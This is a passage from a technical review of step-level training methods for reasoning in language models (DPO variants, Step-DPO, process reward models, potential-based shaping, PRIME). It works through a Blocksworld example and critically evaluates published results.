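to the loss, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives it. This term is close to 0 when $p$ is small and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. In the common formula from *DeepSeekMath*, where imitation has $c_t = 1$, it corresponds to $c_t = -p/(1-p)$, which is −0.67 at $p = 0.4$ and −0.11 at $p = 0.1$. The push fades as the token becomes rare. Simply reversing the sign of imitation would keep the coefficient at −1 and go on driving the probability down long after the model had stopped making the mistake.

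Unlikelihood training does not control which steps gain the probability taken from a penalised step. If the hand is holding C, making "pick up A" less likely could make the legal step "put down C" more likely, but it could also raise the probability of "pick up B", which is just as illegal as "pick up A".

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, works from pairs. Each pair has a context $x$, a preferred continuation $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. The loss is

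$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

averaged over the pairs. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training began. Each logarithm measures how much more (or less) likely a continuation has become since then. The sigmoid $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and the loss falls as the preferred continuation gains on the rejected one. The constant $\beta$ controls how closely the model must stay to the frozen copy.

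The formula comes from a reinforcement learning problem. Suppose every continuation has a reward $r(x,y)$, and trainers want a high average reward minus $\beta$ times a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The best possible model is then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant that is the same for every continuation of $x$. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, sets the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ at $\sigma(r_w-r_l)$, so the constant cancels. Fitting this probability to the recorded preferences gives the DPO loss, which requires neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples during training.

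### When the preferred step becomes less likely

In the Blocksworld example, the context is the puzzle plus "unstack C from A", the preferred step is "put down C" and the rejected step is "pick up A". Both steps start with probability 0.4, and $\beta = 1$. Both logarithms are 0, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=\log 2\approx 0.69$.

Now suppose that training moves the two probabilities to 0.3 and 0.1. The loss becomes

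$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\log\tfrac{0.3}{0.4}-\log\tfrac{0.1}{0.4}\right)=-\log\sigma(\log 3)=-\log 0.75\approx 0.29.$$

By this measure training has gone well, although the good step is less likely than before. The total probability of all other steps has risen from 0.2 to 0.6. Some of that increase may have gone to legal steps such as "stack C on B", but some may have gone to invalid ones such as "pick up B". The loss would be exactly the same if the good step had a probability of 0.6 and the bad step 0.2, because the two steps started out equally likely and so only the ratio between them matters.

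This is a known defect of DPO. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) cites theoretical work finding that DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers faster than it raises that of preferred ones. Differentiating the loss reveals part of the reason. The loss is $p_w/p_l$ times as sensitive to the rejected probability as to the preferred one, a factor that grows from 1 to 3 over the course of the example. Shared parameters also contribute. If the network had a separate adjustable score for each step, raising the preferred step's score and lowering the other equally would always make the preferred step more likely. In a real network the two steps share parameters, so an update that suppresses the rejected step can also make the preferred one less likely. The risk is probably greatest when the steps are nearly identical, such as two lines of algebra that differ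 in one sign.

One remedy is to add an imitation term for the preferred step. ORPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, does this. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GPO*, give its loss as

$$-\log p_w-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w}-\log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right),$$

with $p$ averaged over the tokens of each answer. If each Blocksworld step is treated as one token, the move from 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.3 and 0.1 raises the first term from 0.92 to 1.20 and lowers the second from 0.69λ to 0.23λ. The total therefore rises for any weight $\lambda$ below about 0.62. Above that, even ORPO would accept the move.

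Another remedy is DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024. It subtracts a penalty inside the sigmoid whenever the preferred answer's probability falls below its probability under the reference model. With a penalty weight of 5, the loss in the example would rise from 0.69 to 0.88 instead of falling to 0.29.

Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that DPO penalises a solution with one arithmetic slip as heavily as a hopeless one. They use graded verdicts instead. A language model scores each solution from 0 to 1, and the preference probability is set to $\sigma(U_w-U_l)$, where $U$ is the score. Even a perfect solution is then preferred to a worthless one with probability only $\sigma(1)\approx 0.73$, so in theory there is a finite gap between the two at which training should stop. Ordinary DPO has no such stopping point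 when the verdict on a pair is always the same. Mohsin and colleagues report gains of up to 6.6 percentage points in mathematics and say that their method complements step-level supervision. However, a target for the gap does not determine how probable either solution should be.

### Contrasting single steps

Trainers usually apply DPO to whole solutions. Like an outcome reward, it then penalises the good steps of a failed solution along with the bad one. If two solutions start with exactly the same words, the shared part cancels out of the loss, but separately sampled solutions rarely start the same way.

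*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) solves this by changing the data while keeping the same loss. It includes the correct steps $s_1,\dots,s_{k-1}$ in the context $x$ and contrasts only the first wrong step with a correct replacement. The pair in the Blocksworld example has this form. The loss excludes the rest of P4, so training does not penalise the legal first step.

Lai and colleagues report a gain of nearly 3 points on MATH for models with more than 70 billion parameters, using 10,000 such pairs and fewer than 500 training steps. Qwen2-72B-Instruct reached 70.8% on MATH and 94.0% on GSM8K. They also found that reasoning steps written by the model made better training data than those written by people or GPT-4, whose wording was unlike the model's.

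There are several ways to obtain the pairs. *Step-Controlled DPO* creates solutions that start to go wrong at a specified step. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes methods that take good and bad branches from a tree search. It also describes CausalFlow, which changes individual steps of a failed run to find out which caused the failure. Setlur and colleagues look for the "first pit", the step after which the model's own completions lead, on average, to a wrong answer. In their experiments, ordinary DPO largely stopped improving as the number of problems grew, while DPO on first pits did as well as imitation would have with eight times the data. Like rollout labels, though, first pits are identified by the chance of success, so they aren't necessarily invalid steps.

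*CPL* (2024) objects that contrasting only the first error explores too little of the space of possible solutions, and weights its pairs by how much better one step is estimated to be than the other. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, object that the remaining steps also contain useful information. They go back to whole solutions but multiply the gradient of each step $i$ by a weight

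$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}}\ \text{(preferred)},\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}}\ \text{(rejected)},$$

where $r_i$ is a process reward model's score for the step. In a preferred solution the best steps get the strongest push up, and in a rejected one the worst steps get the strongest push down. As $\gamma$ approaches 0 the weights become equal. As it grows, one step takes all the weight.

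In practice the weighting is mild. Suppose the PRM scores the three steps of P4 at 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. With $\gamma=0.5$, the setting Xu and colleagues used, the weights are 0.25, 0.37 and 0.37, so the legal first step still receives a quarter of the penalty. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, no step's weight can be more than $e^{0.5}\approx 1.65$ times that of another in the same solution. The PRM is also rough, because its training labels mark every step of a solution as good if the final answer is right and as bad otherwise.

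The method nevertheless did best in their tests. The table gives accuracy on MATH and then on GSM8K, in per cent.

| Model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 / 77.7 | 24.8 / 70.7 | 28.9 / 79.6 | 30.5 / 81.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 32.6 / 78.5 | 23.4 / 62.3 | 31.8 / 80.1 | 35.0 / 82.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 51.7 / 86.4 | 51.7 / 87.3 | 52.9 / 86.6 | 53.2 / 87.9 |
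| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 53.9 / 88.3 | 20.0 / 27.3 | 54.9 / 88.4 | 55.4 / 89.3 |

Plain DPO caused a severe drop in the Qwen model's accuracy, which both step-level methods avoided. The drop is consistent with the probability of good answers collapsing along with that of bad ones, but Xu and colleagues report only accuracy, so this cause is an inference.

Their gains over the starting model are much smaller. Step-DPO added about a point in most cases, much less than Lai and colleagues had reported for larger models, even though Xu and colleagues used the released Step-DPO models where these existed. On two harder test sets, of 385 and 272 questions, Step-DPO lowered accuracy in five of eight comparisons and Full-Step-DPO raised it in seven, but many of these differences amount to only a few questions. Full-Step-DPO's advantage may also come partly from its weights summing to 1 in each solution, which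 stops long solutions from dominating an update.

The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that training on preferences between steps produces more faithful and interpretable reasoning than training on final answers alone. The figures above cannot support that conclusion, because they count correct answers and nobody checked the steps.

### Imitation, single labels and pairs compared

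The tests above don't show whether the benefit comes from having step verdicts or from contrasting steps in pairs. *PRO-Step* comes closer to separating the two. Its question-answering system is based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and searches Wikipedia. The researchers built search trees from 5,000 training questions, with each branch a possible next step, and a generative PRM judged whether each step was correct. They gave each branch a value that combined the PRM's verdict with the quality of the answers further down the tree. Two branches from the same point formed a pair if their values differed by enough, which produced 15,877 pairs.

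The researchers trained three models on this material. They trained the first to imitate the preferred steps, the second on preference pairs with DPO, and the third with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only a good or bad label on each step. The KTO loss is proportional to $1-\sigma(\beta(\rho-z_0))$ for a good step and $1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-\rho))$ for a bad one, where $\rho=\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ and $z_0$ is a reference point.

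| Training method | Exact match, average of five benchmarks | 2WikiMultiHopQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30.2% | 32.9% | 38.8% |
| KTO | 28.0% | 36.1% | 41.8% |
| DPO | 34.5% | 44.1% | 40.5% |

DPO's advantage was largest on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where each question needs facts from several documents. KTO did best on PopQA, where each question needs only one document, but its average was lower than imitation's. Part of that gap comes from Bamboogle, a set of only 125 questions on which KTO scored 20.8% and imitation scored 31.2%.

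*PRO-Step* attributes the result to pairwise contrast, which is plausible, but the three methods used somewhat different information. The KTO labels came only from the PRM's step assessments, while the pairs also reflected how well each branch turned out. In another experiment, DPO still averaged 32.7% with pairs built without the PRM, using only the quality of final answers. That is 2.5 points above imitation of steps chosen with the PRM's help, and adding the PRM's assessments to the pairs gained a further 1.8. This suggests that contrast contributed at least as much as the step assessments.

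The researchers also had the model rewrite bad steps using the PRM's comments, to get more preferred examples, but exact match fell by 10.7 points. They attribute the drop to a drift from how the model normally searches and reasons, which fits Lai and colleagues' finding about steps written by others.

### The link to reinforcement learning

Yu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, DPO on steps and reinforcement learning have the same solution. Their proof uses the advantage of each step. Let $Q$ be the chance of eventually reaching the right answer from a given point. A step's advantage $A$ is $Q$ after the step minus $Q$ before it.

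The theorem concerns pairs of steps that continue the same prefix. The reference model writes both, and their advantages determine the preference. The model that minimises the DPO loss on such pairs is then also the one that maximises

$$\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\sum_i\log\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\,e^{A(y_i)/\beta}\right].$$

The exponential gives each step more weight the more it improves the chance of success, an approach known as advantage-weighted reinforcement learning. Without the exponential, this would be plain imitation of the reference model's own steps. The proof follows an earlier one by Setlur and colleagues. DPO's best solution is proportional to the reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, so replacing the reward with the advantage gives each step a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{A/\beta}$. Maximising the weighted sum gives the same probabilities.

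In the Blocksworld example, suppose the chance of success is 0.75 after "put down C", 0 after "pick up A" and 0.5 after anything else. The chance of success before the step is $0.4\times0.75+0.4\times0+0.2\times0.5=0.4$, so the advantages are +0.35, −0.4 and +0.1. With $\beta=1$, the probabilities of choosing these steps change from 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to about 0.54, 0.25 and 0.21. With $\beta=0.1$, the probability of "put down C" rises to 0.96 and that of "pick up A" falls to nearly 0.

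The theorem does not rule out the defect described above, even though the good step gains in both cases. It describes the ideal end point of training, where all possible steps have been compared often enough and preferences vary as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. A limited set of pairs, each with a fixed verdict, does not determine the overall level of the probabilities. Like rollout labels, the advantages are also only as accurate as the grader behind them.

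Yu and colleagues' method, guided pivotal optimisation (GPO), differs somewhat from the variant in the theorem. It estimates $Q$ after each step from four completions, picks the step with the largest advantage, generates new continuations from there, and compares them as a whole. They tested it mainly on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 82.4% with ordinary DPO to 86.8%, and accuracy improved in all 35 combinations of five training algorithms and seven benchmarks. Some of these gains are small in absolute terms. For example, the rise from 20.0% to 26.7% on the AIME 2024 competition is two more correct answers out of 30.

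The choice of step to restart from seems to matter. With proximal policy optimisation in place of DPO, restarting from the selected step gave 87.9% on MATH, compared with 79.9% for a random step. The extra computation made data preparation take about 1.8 times as long.

### Training on broken plans: PDDL-INSTRUCT

Planning allows a stricter test because VAL can check the steps themselves. Verma and colleagues named their method PDDL-INSTRUCT after the Planning Domain Definition Language, in which the rules and problems are written. They trained Llama-3-8B to write out the state before and after every action and to check each action's preconditions.

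The first phase is supervised. Given a domain, a problem and a plan, the model learns to explain why each action is or isn't valid. Some plans contain deliberate errors, such as actions with unmet preconditions or wrongly applied effects, changes to facts that should have stayed the same, or failure to reach the goal. In the sample prompts, the broken plan is part of the input, so the model learns to diagnose broken plans rather than write them.

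One of those samples contains a mistake in its model answer. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, and the broken plan includes a step that stacks A without first picking it up. The model answer correctly identifies this error, but its proposed fix puts A on B before picking up B, which is illegal because B then has A on top of it. This sample shows that an explanation can be wrong even when the verdict is right, though it is unclear whether other training examples contain similar errors.

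In the second phase the model writes its own plans as chains of state, action and next state. VAL checks every link, and training then proceeds in two stages. The loss in the first stage concerns individual steps:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{step}}=|s\,\triangle\,s'|+0.1\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{feedback}}.$$

The first term counts the facts that appear in either the state the model wrote ($s$) or the correct state ($s'$), but not both. The feedback term is 0 for a valid action, 1 for an unmet precondition or a wrongly applied effect, and 1.5 for a missed goal. If the model wrote "unstack C from A" and then failed to record that A was clear, the first term would be 1. An unmet precondition adds only 0.1 to the loss, so the loss as printed penalises errors in tracking the blocks far more than illegal moves.

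In the second stage, the loss applies to whole plans. It includes a fixed penalty of 2.0 for an invalid plan, and half the cross-entropy between VAL's verdict and the model's prediction of that verdict. The cycle of writing, checking and training then repeats up to 10 or 15 times.

In these formulas, a count of wrong facts or a fixed penalty is calculated from finished text, so it provides no gradient for updating the model's parameters. (Semantic loss avoids this by penalising probabilities instead.) The paper does not explain how its training solved this problem. It also reports results for GPT-4, whose parameters are not public, without explaining how these losses could be applied to it. The Llama figures are therefore safer to use.

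Verma and colleagues tested the models on 100 tasks in each of three domains: Blocksworld, Mystery Blocksworld and Logistics. Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules as Blocksworld but disguised names, and Logistics involves delivering packages by truck and aeroplane. A plan counted as correct only if VAL accepted it, and the models got no feedback during the test.

| Llama-3-8B | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Logistics |
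|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28% | 1% | 11% |
| First phase only | 78% | 32% | 23% |
| Second phase only, detailed feedback | 72% | 17% | 45% |
| Both phases, binary feedback | 89% | 49% | 72% |
| Both phases, detailed feedback | 94% | 64% | 79% |

The rows with feedback use the 15-cycle limit. The gains over the untrained model are far too large to be chance, and both phases clearly contribute. The effect of detailed feedback is less certain. On Blocksworld the difference is five tasks out of 100, which could easily be luck, though the direction was the same in all twelve comparisons (two models, three domains and two cycle limits). The two kinds of feedback are also more alike than their names imply. In the sample prompts, even "binary" feedback includes VAL's log with the failed action, and the detailed version adds advice on repair and an explanation of each action.

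The experiment does not show how much the broken plans helped, because it includes no comparison with a model trained on the same number of correct plans and no broken ones.

Some plans failed because they broke a rule, and others only because they missed the goal. On Blocksworld, 1.8% of plans only missed the goal. Counting these together with the successful plans, about 96% contained no reported invalid step, compared with about 73% on Mystery Blocksworld and 85% on Logistics. Wrongly applied effects were the most common failure in the latter two domains, which suggests that the model mainly lost track of the state.

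How far these results show internalisation depends on whether the model had met the test domains in training. Verma and colleagues describe the test as using "new, unseen planning domains and problems", but their supplement prints Blocksworld prompts for both training phases, so Blocksworld was not new. They do not list the training domains, so it is unclear whether the other two were new. Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules as Blocksworld, so success there shows at most that the model can cope with new names. The 94% is good evidence that the model learned to solve new problems in a familiar domain without a checker, but it does not show transfer to new rules. Fine-tuned planners tend to fail on domains withheld from their training.

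## Reinforcement learning with a reward for each step

Contrastive training compares steps collected in advance, while reinforcement learning scores the steps the model is currently writing, so the feedback stays relevant as the model's mistakes change. Because each step affects the ones after it, the algorithm has to decide how much of the final result, and of each score along the way, to attribute to each step. Researchers call this problem credit assignment.

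### From step scores to updates

Suppose that a solution has $K$ steps and that step $k$ earns the reward $r_k$. The return from step $h$ is the sum of the rewards from there to the end:

$$G_h=\sum_{k=h}^{K} r_k.$$

Basic policy-gradient methods use this return, usually minus some average, as the coefficient $c_t$ for every token of step $h$. Earlier rewards drop out because a step cannot affect what came before it. If only the final answer earns a reward, every step has the same return, which is outcome supervision. (Many versions also multiply later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1.)

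*DeepSeekMath* adapts this idea to GRPO. A PRM scores every step of every answer in the group. The algorithm pools the scores into one set $\mathbf R$, normalises them, and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards:

$$\hat A_{i,t}=\sum_{j:\,\mathrm{end}(j)\ge t}\frac{r_{i,j}-\mathrm{mean}(\mathbf R)}{\mathrm{std}(\mathbf R)}.$$

Here $r_{i,j}$ is the score of step $j$ in answer $i$, and $\mathrm{end}(j)$ is the position of that step's last token.

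For the four Blocksworld plans, a checker can replace the PRM. A valid step scores 1 and an invalid one 0. Everything after the first illegal move counts as invalid, as it does after a failed tactic in the Lean method described earlier. Nine of the 13 steps are valid, so the mean is 9/13 and the standard deviation is 6/13. This gives a normalised reward of +0.67 for each valid step and −1.5 for each invalid one. Adding these up from each step to the end of its plan gives the following advantages.

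| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (reaches the goal) | +2.67 | +2.00 | +1.33 | +0.67 |
| P2 (illegal at step 1) | −3.00 | −1.50 | | |
| P3 (legal, wrong tower) | +2.67 | +2.00 | +1.33 | +0.67 |
| P4 (illegal at step 2) | −2.33 | −3.00 | −1.50 | |

"Unstack C from A" gets +2.67 in P1 and P3 but −2.33 in P4, where two invalid steps follow it. Over the whole group it still comes out at +3.0, so averaging works in its favour, as it did with outcome rewards. The sum also favours long plans. Each additional valid step adds about 0.67 to the coefficients of all the steps before it, so a plan gains by picking up B and putting it down again. (Some algorithms use the lowest step score instead of the sum, mainly to prevent reward hacking.)

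In DeepSeek's tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, process-supervised GRPO did better than the outcome-supervised version on two benchmarks. The process reward model (PRM) had learned from rollouts, so its scores measured the chance of reaching a correct answer more than the validity of each step. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) put the benefit of such automatically trained PRMs at only 1–2%, which they thought cast serious doubt on the models' usefulness.

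### One score for the whole plan

A simpler method turns the verdicts into one number per plan, the share of its steps that are valid, and mixes it with the outcome:

$$R=\lambda R_{\text{process}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{outcome}}.$$

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) uses this formula in an experiment described below. The next table applies the formula to the four plans, with the group-relative advantage in brackets.

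| Plan | Outcome only | Share of valid steps | Equal mix ($\lambda=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 (+1.73) | 1 (+0.96) | 1 (+1.53) |
| P2 | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−1.35) | 0 (−1.09) |
| P3 | 0 (−0.58) | 1 (+0.96) | 0.5 (+0.22) |
| P4 | 0 (−0.58) | 1/3 (−0.58) | 0.17 (−0.65) |

Validity alone does not distinguish P1, which succeeds, from P3, which builds the wrong tower. The equal mix puts all four plans in a sensible order, but training still makes P3 slightly more likely. P3's reward is $\lambda$ and the group mean is $0.25+\lambda/3$, so P3 scores above the mean whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.375.

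A smaller weight $\lambda$ would fix this group, but not a group in which every plan fails. If the model had not sampled P1, the rewards of P2, P3 and P4 would be 0, $\lambda$ and $\lambda/3$. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so $\lambda$ cancels, and the advantages are −1.07, +1.34 and −0.27 however small $\lambda$ is. The validity reward provides a signal here, which outcome rewards would not, but it pushes the model towards P3, which builds the wrong tower using legal moves.

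### Potential-based shaping

Researchers in reinforcement learning had met this problem long before language models. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, recall a simulated bicycle whose trainers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in small circles near the start. Their remedy, potential-based shaping, gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

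$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

With $\gamma=1$, the extra rewards over a whole plan cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\Phi(s_k)-\Phi(s_{k-1})\big]=\Phi(s_K)-\Phi(s_0).$$

By convention the potential is 0 once a plan has ended, so the extra rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every plan from a given starting point. Adding a constant to every plan's total reward does not change which policy has the highest average. The terms still cancel when rewards are discounted. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: for any extra reward of a different form, there is some environment in which it makes the wrong policy optimal.

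In Blocksworld, a natural potential is $1-d/4$, where $d$ is the smallest number of moves needed to reach the goal from the current state. At the start $d=4$, so the potential is 0. Each of P1's four steps brings the state one move closer to the goal and receives 0.25 (the last one combines the outcome reward of 1 with a shaping term of −0.75). P3 receives +0.25 for each of its first two steps, then −0.25 each for picking up B and stacking it on A. If the simulator stops at the first illegal move, P4 receives +0.25 and then −0.25, and P2 receives 0.

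These step rewards are much more informative than an outcome alone, since they reward the good opening of P3 and penalise its detour. Picking up B and putting it down again would earn −0.25 and then +0.25, so the model no longer gains reward by making a move and undoing it. But the totals are still 1, 0, 0 and 0. An algorithm given only the totals would behave exactly as before, so training has to apply the shaping terms at each step.

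Shaping therefore cannot make a legal failure better than an illegal one, and it cannot correct a bad test of the outcome. If the grader read only the last line and accepted P4, P4 would remain as good as P1 under any potential. A bonus for valid steps can change that because it alters the objective, but this also means it loses the guarantee that shaping provides. Trainers can use shaping to learn the same goal faster, but they have to reward validity if they want valid traces for their own sake.

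### Rewards for progress

In mathematics nobody knows how many steps remain, but rollouts can estimate the chance of success. Setlur and colleagues reward a step $a$ in state $s$ for its progress. This is the same advantage that GPO estimates, but measured with a model $\mu$ of the trainers' choice, called the prover:

$$A^{\mu}(s,a)=Q^{\mu}(s,a)-V^{\mu}(s).$$

Here $V^\mu$ is the prover's chance of success before the step and $Q^\mu$ is its chance afterwards. Using $Q^\mu$ as the reward would mix up the quality of a step with the quality of the position it started from. In one of the paper's examples, a step that lowers the chance of success by 5 points from a promising position would get a higher reward than one that raises it by 20 points from a poor position.

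The coefficient for each step is then

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\alpha A^{\mu}(s,a),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\alpha$ sets the weight of progress. This is close to shaping with the prover's chance of success as the potential, but with one important difference. Each step gets credit for its own progress only. If the algorithm also added the progress of all later steps, the terms would cancel, and the average update would point in the same direction as with outcome rewards alone. Progress rewards can change the course of training because they skip that sum, and for this reason they don't inherit the guarantee of Ng, Harada and Russell.

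If the prover $\mu$ is the model in training, its advantages add nothing, because standard algorithms already compute them from the outcome. A very strong prover is no better, because it can reach the right answer from almost any partial solution, so its advantages differ little between a good step and a useless one. When Setlur and colleagues used a strong prover's $Q$ values as rewards, the models learned only to rephrase the question.

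A convenient prover is the best of $K$ attempts by the original model, which succeeds with probability $1-(1-Q)^K$, where $Q$ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If $Q$ is 5% after one step and 15% after another, $K=4$ raises these chances to 19% and 48%, widening the gap from 10 percentage points to 29. With $K=128$, both chances exceed 99% and the gap nearly disappears. In the researchers' experiments on search, $K=4$ worked better than 2 or 32.

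They then trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH. Training with progress rewards improved accuracy over the starting models by 11% for the smaller model and 15% for the larger one. These gains were over 7% larger than those from outcome rewards alone, and progress rewards reached the same accuracy as outcome rewards about six times as fast. The 2-billion-parameter prover was the better choice even for the larger solver. Training with outcome rewards alone also narrowed the range of solutions. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the smaller model trained this way did worse than its supervised version, while the one trained with progress rewards did better.

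All of these figures are based on right answers. Setlur and colleagues explicitly reject validity as the aim, arguing that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach the answer. Their results are good evidence that step rewards can speed up learning, but they don't show that the steps became more valid.

### Step rewards from outcome labels: PRIME

Rollouts take a lot of compute, and a process reward model (PRM) goes out of date as the solver changes. To keep its reward model current, *DeepSeekMath* continued training it between rounds, with 10% old data mixed in. In 2025, Cui and colleagues introduced PRIME (process reinforcement through implicit rewards), which needs only outcome labels and updates its PRM during training.

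The underlying idea comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). Instead of adding a scoring layer to a language model, the method defines the reward for a whole answer $y$ through the probabilities of two models, one in training ($\pi_\phi$) and a frozen reference:

$$r_\phi(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}=\sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}.$$

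Training adjusts $\phi$ until this total predicts whether the answer is right. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm splits into one term per token, and these terms serve as the rewards. For example, suppose $\beta=1$ and each step below is a single token. If "put down C" has a probability of 0.8 under $\pi_\phi$ and 0.4 under the reference, its reward is $\log(0.8/0.4)\approx +0.69$. If "pick up A" has a probability of 0.1 under $\pi_\phi$ and 0.4 under the reference, its reward is $\log(0.1/0.4)\approx -1.39$.

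The split is more than a bookkeeping trick. The sum of the rewards up to token $t$ satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\le t})}=\beta\log \mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta}\,\middle|\,y_{\le t}\right].$$

The right side averages the predicted outcome over all the ways the reference model might finish the answer, with extra weight on the best ones. *MT-RewardTree* (2025), which applies the method to machine translation, treats this sum as a counterpart of $Q$ and the process reward as the difference between successive values. So these rewards also measure progress, as estimated by a model trained only on outcomes.

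In each round of PRIME, the solver writes several answers to every question, and a fixed rule marks them right or wrong. These marks are used to update $\pi_\phi$, which supplies the token rewards. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains, the algorithm then combines the returns from these rewards with the outcome reward. It compares each answer with the average of the others in its group, without dividing by the standard deviation.

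The identity above holds for any $\pi_\phi$, even a badly trained one. It guarantees that the token rewards agree with the model's prediction of the outcome, but that prediction may be wrong. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* also reports that training on Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no further improvement. Those labels come from rollouts and also measure the chance of success, so they may have added little information. Labels from a formal checker would be a fairer test of whether step labels provide information that outcomes don't.

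### Whether outcome rewards are enough

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) give a theoretical reason to doubt that a verdict on each step is needed. Outcome supervision had seemed to need far more data, because a verdict on one complete solution gives little information about very different ones. For example, if a better policy is twice as likely as the old one to take the right step at each of 20 points, it is about a million times as likely to produce the whole solution, and the old policy's data may not contain a single example of that solution.

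Jia and colleagues make a weaker assumption about the data. They require every combination of state and action that a good policy would reach to appear often enough across the collected solutions, but not necessarily all in the same solution. Under this assumption, they prove that outcome supervision needs at most as much data as process supervision multiplied by a factor that grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the number of steps.

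The assumption suits Blocksworld, where many plans pass through the same arrangement of blocks. In written reasoning, the state is the whole text so far, so two solutions that differ in an early word never share a state again, and covering individual steps amounts to covering whole solutions. The theorem still holds, but its assumption is much harder to meet for both kinds of supervision. The theorem also describes what a well-designed learner could do with the data, which GRPO may not achieve. Jia and colleagues attribute the gap seen in practice to the algorithms.

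In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single competition problem, which it initially solved in only 3.9% of attempts. Outcome rewards raised this rate to 10.2%, while rewards for reaching any of five milestones in the solution, as judged by another language model, raised it to 92.2%. This is an idealised case, because the researchers could tailor the milestones to one problem and tested the model on the same one. Even so, the result contradicts the common view that reinforcement learning can only make a model's existing successes more frequent.

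Their other task, reproducing an exact sentence, shows a drawback of rewards that lack the shaping guarantee. Rewarding closeness to the target raised one small model's rate of exact matches from about 0.5% to nearly 50%. But a model that had already practised the sentence produced fewer exact matches with this reward than with a plain right-or-wrong reward, probably because near misses earned almost as much reward as exact matches.

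DeepSeek abandoned process reward models (PRMs) for practical reasons when it built its reasoning model R1. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues explain that steps in general reasoning are hard to define. They also found it hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human labels did not scale. They add that a learned PRM leads to reward hacking, and that retraining it takes extra resources and complicates training. They still considered PRMs useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search. Their objections apply much less to tasks with a formal checker, where the steps and rules are explicit.

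In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) built two sets of synthetic problems, one on chains of linear equations and one on logical implications. About half of the problems had no answer, and the model was meant to recognise these. They tried many process rewards. They split the working at sentences, line breaks or explicit step markers, and scored the steps with a language model, with measures of the model's uncertainty, or by matching intermediate values against the known ones. None gave a useful learning signal for any of the three models tested, which had between 0.6 and 3 billion parameters.

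They describe these attempts only briefly and give no scores, so it is hard to tell why even matching the known values failed. Adding a correct solution to every group of sampled answers did help. In the Blocksworld example, this would mean inserting P1 by hand when the model had produced only P2, P3 and P4. That would restore the outcome rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 and their advantages. On the equation problems, plain GRPO left all three models at 50%, because they answered "Unknown" every time. With the added solutions, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 99.3%, but the other two reached only 65.7% and 60.6%. Starting with easier problems took the 3-billion-parameter model to 94.1% but left the smallest at 50%.

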